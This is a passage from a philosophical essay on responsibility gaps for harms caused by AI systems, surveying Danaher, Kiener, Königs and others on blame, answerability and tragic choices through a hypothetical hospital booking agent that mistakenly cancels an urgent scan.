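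People may also treat a robot differently in person than their answers online suggest. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) studied how people treat a robot that admits to wrongdoing. In two online studies with videos, people were sometimes willing to punish the robot, apparently because it seemed to lack feelings. In a third study, in a laboratory, they were unwilling to blame or punish it. Danaher mentions an older experiment by Kim and Hinds, in which people blamed a delivery robot less if it explained what it was doing. He considers this a bias, because an explanation doesn't change whether a robot is capable of wrongdoing. Blaming a person less after an explanation is often reasonable, because the explanation can reveal an excuse.

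None of these experiments directly tests Kiener's claim that people have an interest in being owed an answer. A direct test would need participants who had lost something themselves, perhaps a payment that a program had cancelled by mistake. Researchers could give everyone the same explanation, but tell only half that the person explaining owed it to them, and that they could demand more or let the matter drop. If that half were no more satisfied than the others, Kiener's claim would look weaker, though people can have interests they don't notice. Researchers could then let everyone pay to punish the person who had explained, to see whether being owed an answer makes people less eager for retribution.

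### How much harm a gap in blame does

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that gaps do much harm even if they exist. A common worry is that people who can escape blame will become careless. Königs replies that a gap can arise only if nobody was careless or malicious. An engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks is to blame if it injures someone, even though she could not predict what it would do. Others may punish her and make her pay compensation. Only people who took proper care escape blame, so everyone still has a reason to be careful.

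Champagne rejects Königs's view that people can recognise a responsibility gap without feeling any pressure to close it. Such a gap is a concern partly because people may not know how much care is enough. Königs admits that this is hard to say with a new and unpredictable technology, and that people will sometimes get too much blame and sometimes too little. If a court can't tell whether six weeks of testing was enough, a company may be tempted to stop after four. An obligation to answer would help, because the company would have to say what it tested, and why it stopped, before anyone had proved it was at fault.

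Königs also rejects Sparrow's argument that killing enemies when nobody is responsible for their deaths treats them like vermin. Even if nobody was responsible for what an autonomous weapon did, it could obey the usual rules for fighting justly by sparing civilians, causing no disproportionate harm and using the least harmful means available. An army could show respect in other ways, such as putting up a monument or observing a minute's silence. Königs also thinks saving even one life would matter more than sending a respectful message.

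But the relatives can't learn from a monument why the aircraft attacked. Königs understands responsibility as being justly open to praise or blame, so his argument shows at most that we don't need someone to blame. Relatives who accept that no one was at fault may still feel that the army has treated the deaths as unimportant if nobody will discuss them.

He also considers whether a gap is bad because it frustrates people who want to blame somebody. He thinks this frustration is a minor harm, and that it would be odd to want more people to be blameworthy so that others could enjoy blaming them. It would certainly be strange to hope that the manager had been careless. But Danaher worries more about scapegoating and distrust than about frustration itself, and even an unreasonable desire to blame someone could lead to both.

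Kraaijeveld thinks people should learn to control the desire for retribution. He argues that the intuitions behind it do not justify acting on it when a robot does harm and there is no clear candidate for blame, and that people can restrain these intuitions much as they can restrain unwanted biases. This is sensible advice for legislators and newspaper editors, but a hospital that gave it to the patient in the week after the injury would make things worse. The hospital would do better to explain what happened, because the patient can't tell whether the anger is misplaced until then.

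### Choices that nobody wants to make

Danaher has since defended some responsibility gaps in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), which discusses choices in which a person cannot meet one moral obligation without failing another. For example, a doctor may have the time and equipment to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Some philosophers deny that this is a real conflict, arguing that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, or that the doctor should save whoever is likely to gain more years of healthy life. Danaher follows Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams in thinking that the obligation to the other patient remains, so even the best choice leaves a moral stain.

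People cope with tragic choices by persuading themselves that there was no real loss, by handing the choice to somebody else, or by choosing and living with the result. Handing the choice to another person also hands them the burden. Danaher thinks that handing it to a machine can create less of a burden, but only if we accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what the machine chose. He does not claim that such responsibility gaps are always good. Some systems increase the burden of tragic choices, which creates a further tragedy for their designers.

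The agent should have kept the booking for the cancelled scan, so that case was not a tragic choice. But suppose two patients need scans equally urgently, and the agent gives one of them the last slot. The clinician doesn't have to choose, and the patient who misses out can't fairly blame her. That patient could still ask why there was only one slot and how the agent decides between such patients. Somebody at the hospital could answer these questions without having made the choice.

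So Danaher's argument is better at showing that we can sometimes welcome having nobody to blame than that we can do without anybody to ask. But the two are partly connected, because whoever has to defend the hospital's rule to a disappointed patient takes back some of the burden that the machine removed. Several such conversations a week could be harder on her than making the choices herself.

### What blame would add

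Kiener, in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era*, asks whether people should satisfy or overcome their desire to blame somebody for what AI does. He expects the answer to vary, because blame can help people defend shared values. Without answerability, people would lose something different, a conversation in which they treat one another as equals.

By 2024, Kiener was more sceptical about blame. He thinks a workable and fair practice of strict answerability could rest on mutual respect, support trust in new technology and encourage people to take care, and he challenges others to say what blame would then be for. He doesn't want to abolish blame. If the answers reveal that somebody was at fault, others may blame that person, but he thinks people should wait for fault to emerge rather than set out to find a culprit.

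One could reply that blame defends the victim's worth. If the manager had ignored warnings about the agent, blaming her would be a way of insisting that patients matter. But if she ignored nothing, nobody has denied that they matter, and she can affirm it herself by answering. Resentment would be understandable but would have no appropriate target, and even people who think it essential to moral life need not want it where nobody has done wrong. Oimann and Tollon call the importance of such attitudes a key open question.

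Another objection is that answering demands too little. The patient has lost much of the strength in both legs, and the manager gives up an afternoon. Blame and punishment at least burden the person who receives them. Kiener can point to the further duties that answerability may bring, such as apologising, following the patient's recovery and changing how the hospital uses the agent, which could take months. These duties are demanding and also do some good. They will not satisfy a patient who wants the manager to suffer for its own sake, but it is hard to see why a faultless person should satisfy that wish.

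The challenge is easiest to answer when there is some fault, as with the ten engineers who each overlooked a minor flaw. Blaming them marks each mistake as a mistake, but the blame can't match the size of the loss, and inflating it would be unjust. The engineers' answers could do more for the relatives, because together they might explain how such small errors killed a family.

Leaving blame open gives people a reason to hide their mistakes. If the manager suspects that her weekly sample was too small, she might lose her job for saying so. A hospital could get fuller answers by promising not to blame anyone, but that would also protect people who were careless. The hospital could instead separate the inquiry that informs the patient from any disciplinary case, much as Britain separates inspections of self-driving car crashes from questions of blame. The patient would probably want to know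 the result of both.

Danaher noted in 2016 that a retribution gap gives opponents of retribution an opportunity, because people who can't find a culprit may become more willing to try alternatives to it. Kiener's practice is one such alternative. Since it allows for blame when someone turns out to deserve it, the people in Carlsmith and Darley's research may find it more acceptable than a system that ignored desert.

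### Answering for a system nobody understands

An answer might seem worthless if nobody knows why the system acted as it did. Kiener mentions Inception v3, an image-recognition model that can use more than 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) for a single decision. Nobody could check them all, and even someone who followed every step might not find an explanation people can understand.

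Kiener replies that answering for something is different from explaining its causes, because people answer by giving the reasons for their own conduct. On this view, the manager has to account for her decisions, not the agent's calculations, so she doesn't need to understand a neural network. The patient can also challenge her reasons, for example by asking why she did not treat urgent requests differently, which even a perfect record of the agent's calculations would not explain.

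Yet her justification depends partly on technical facts. She trusted the agent because of the trial. If the agent makes rare mistakes at random, the trial was good evidence and she was right to rely on it. If the agent ignores urgency, a better trial might have revealed the danger, and she may have been careless. The patient can't tell whether her reasons were good without knowing what kind of mistake the agent made. So answering often requires some technical explanation, although the two are not the same.

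Explaining the agent's mistake may not require interpreting its parameters. If the developer ran the patient's two requests through a copy of the agent, and it cancelled the second request however urgent that request was, the hospital would know roughly what had gone wrong. The manager could then explain the mistake and say whether she should have tested for it.

This would be harder if the developer had since replaced the model, or if the result depended on other bookings that nobody had recorded. The manager might then have to admit she doesn't know whether a better trial would have found the problem. Her answer would be honest, but the patient would not know whether to blame her. Königs would call this a problem of knowledge, not a responsibility gap, because there is a fact about whether she was careless even if nobody can discover it. The patient might find that uncertainty harder to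 live with than a clear finding that no one was at fault.

If everyone already knows the lorry driver drove carefully, he may need to say only that he did his best. If the manager said the same on the morning after the cancellation, she would be clearing herself before anyone had investigated. When the system is opaque, she should first say what she doesn't yet know and how she will try to find out.

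### Asking separate questions

Some philosophers think the word "responsibility" causes much of the trouble, because it covers duties, blame, compensation and explanation. They prefer to ask about each separately. Did the manager have a duty to require approval for urgent cancellations? Should the developer have warned her that the agent might overlook urgency? Is either of them to blame? Who should compensate the patient, and who should explain what happened? Each question has an answer, even if it is sometimes "nobody", and on this view gaps appear only when people confuse the questions or treat the machine as a person. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* also considers the present concept of a responsibility gap defective, but proposes replacing it with more precise concepts rather than abandoning it.

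Asking the questions separately would help the hospital. Staff who knew they were offering an explanation would be less likely to say the injury was their fault, and a payment from the insurer would be less likely to be mistaken for an answer. But one of the questions is still who is to blame. If nobody is and the patient badly wants somebody to be, that is still a retribution gap, even if it is called something else. The patient's demand also doesn't depend on mistaking the agent for a person, since it is addressed to the people who chose to use the agent.

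The questions are also connected. The manager's explanation may show that she was careless, that the developer hid a defect, or that neither did anything wrong. This affects whom the patient can fairly blame and may affect who should pay. The hospital should therefore explain first. If it starts by offering money in return for a promise not to discuss the case, the patient may have to decide whether to accept before learning whether anyone was at fault.
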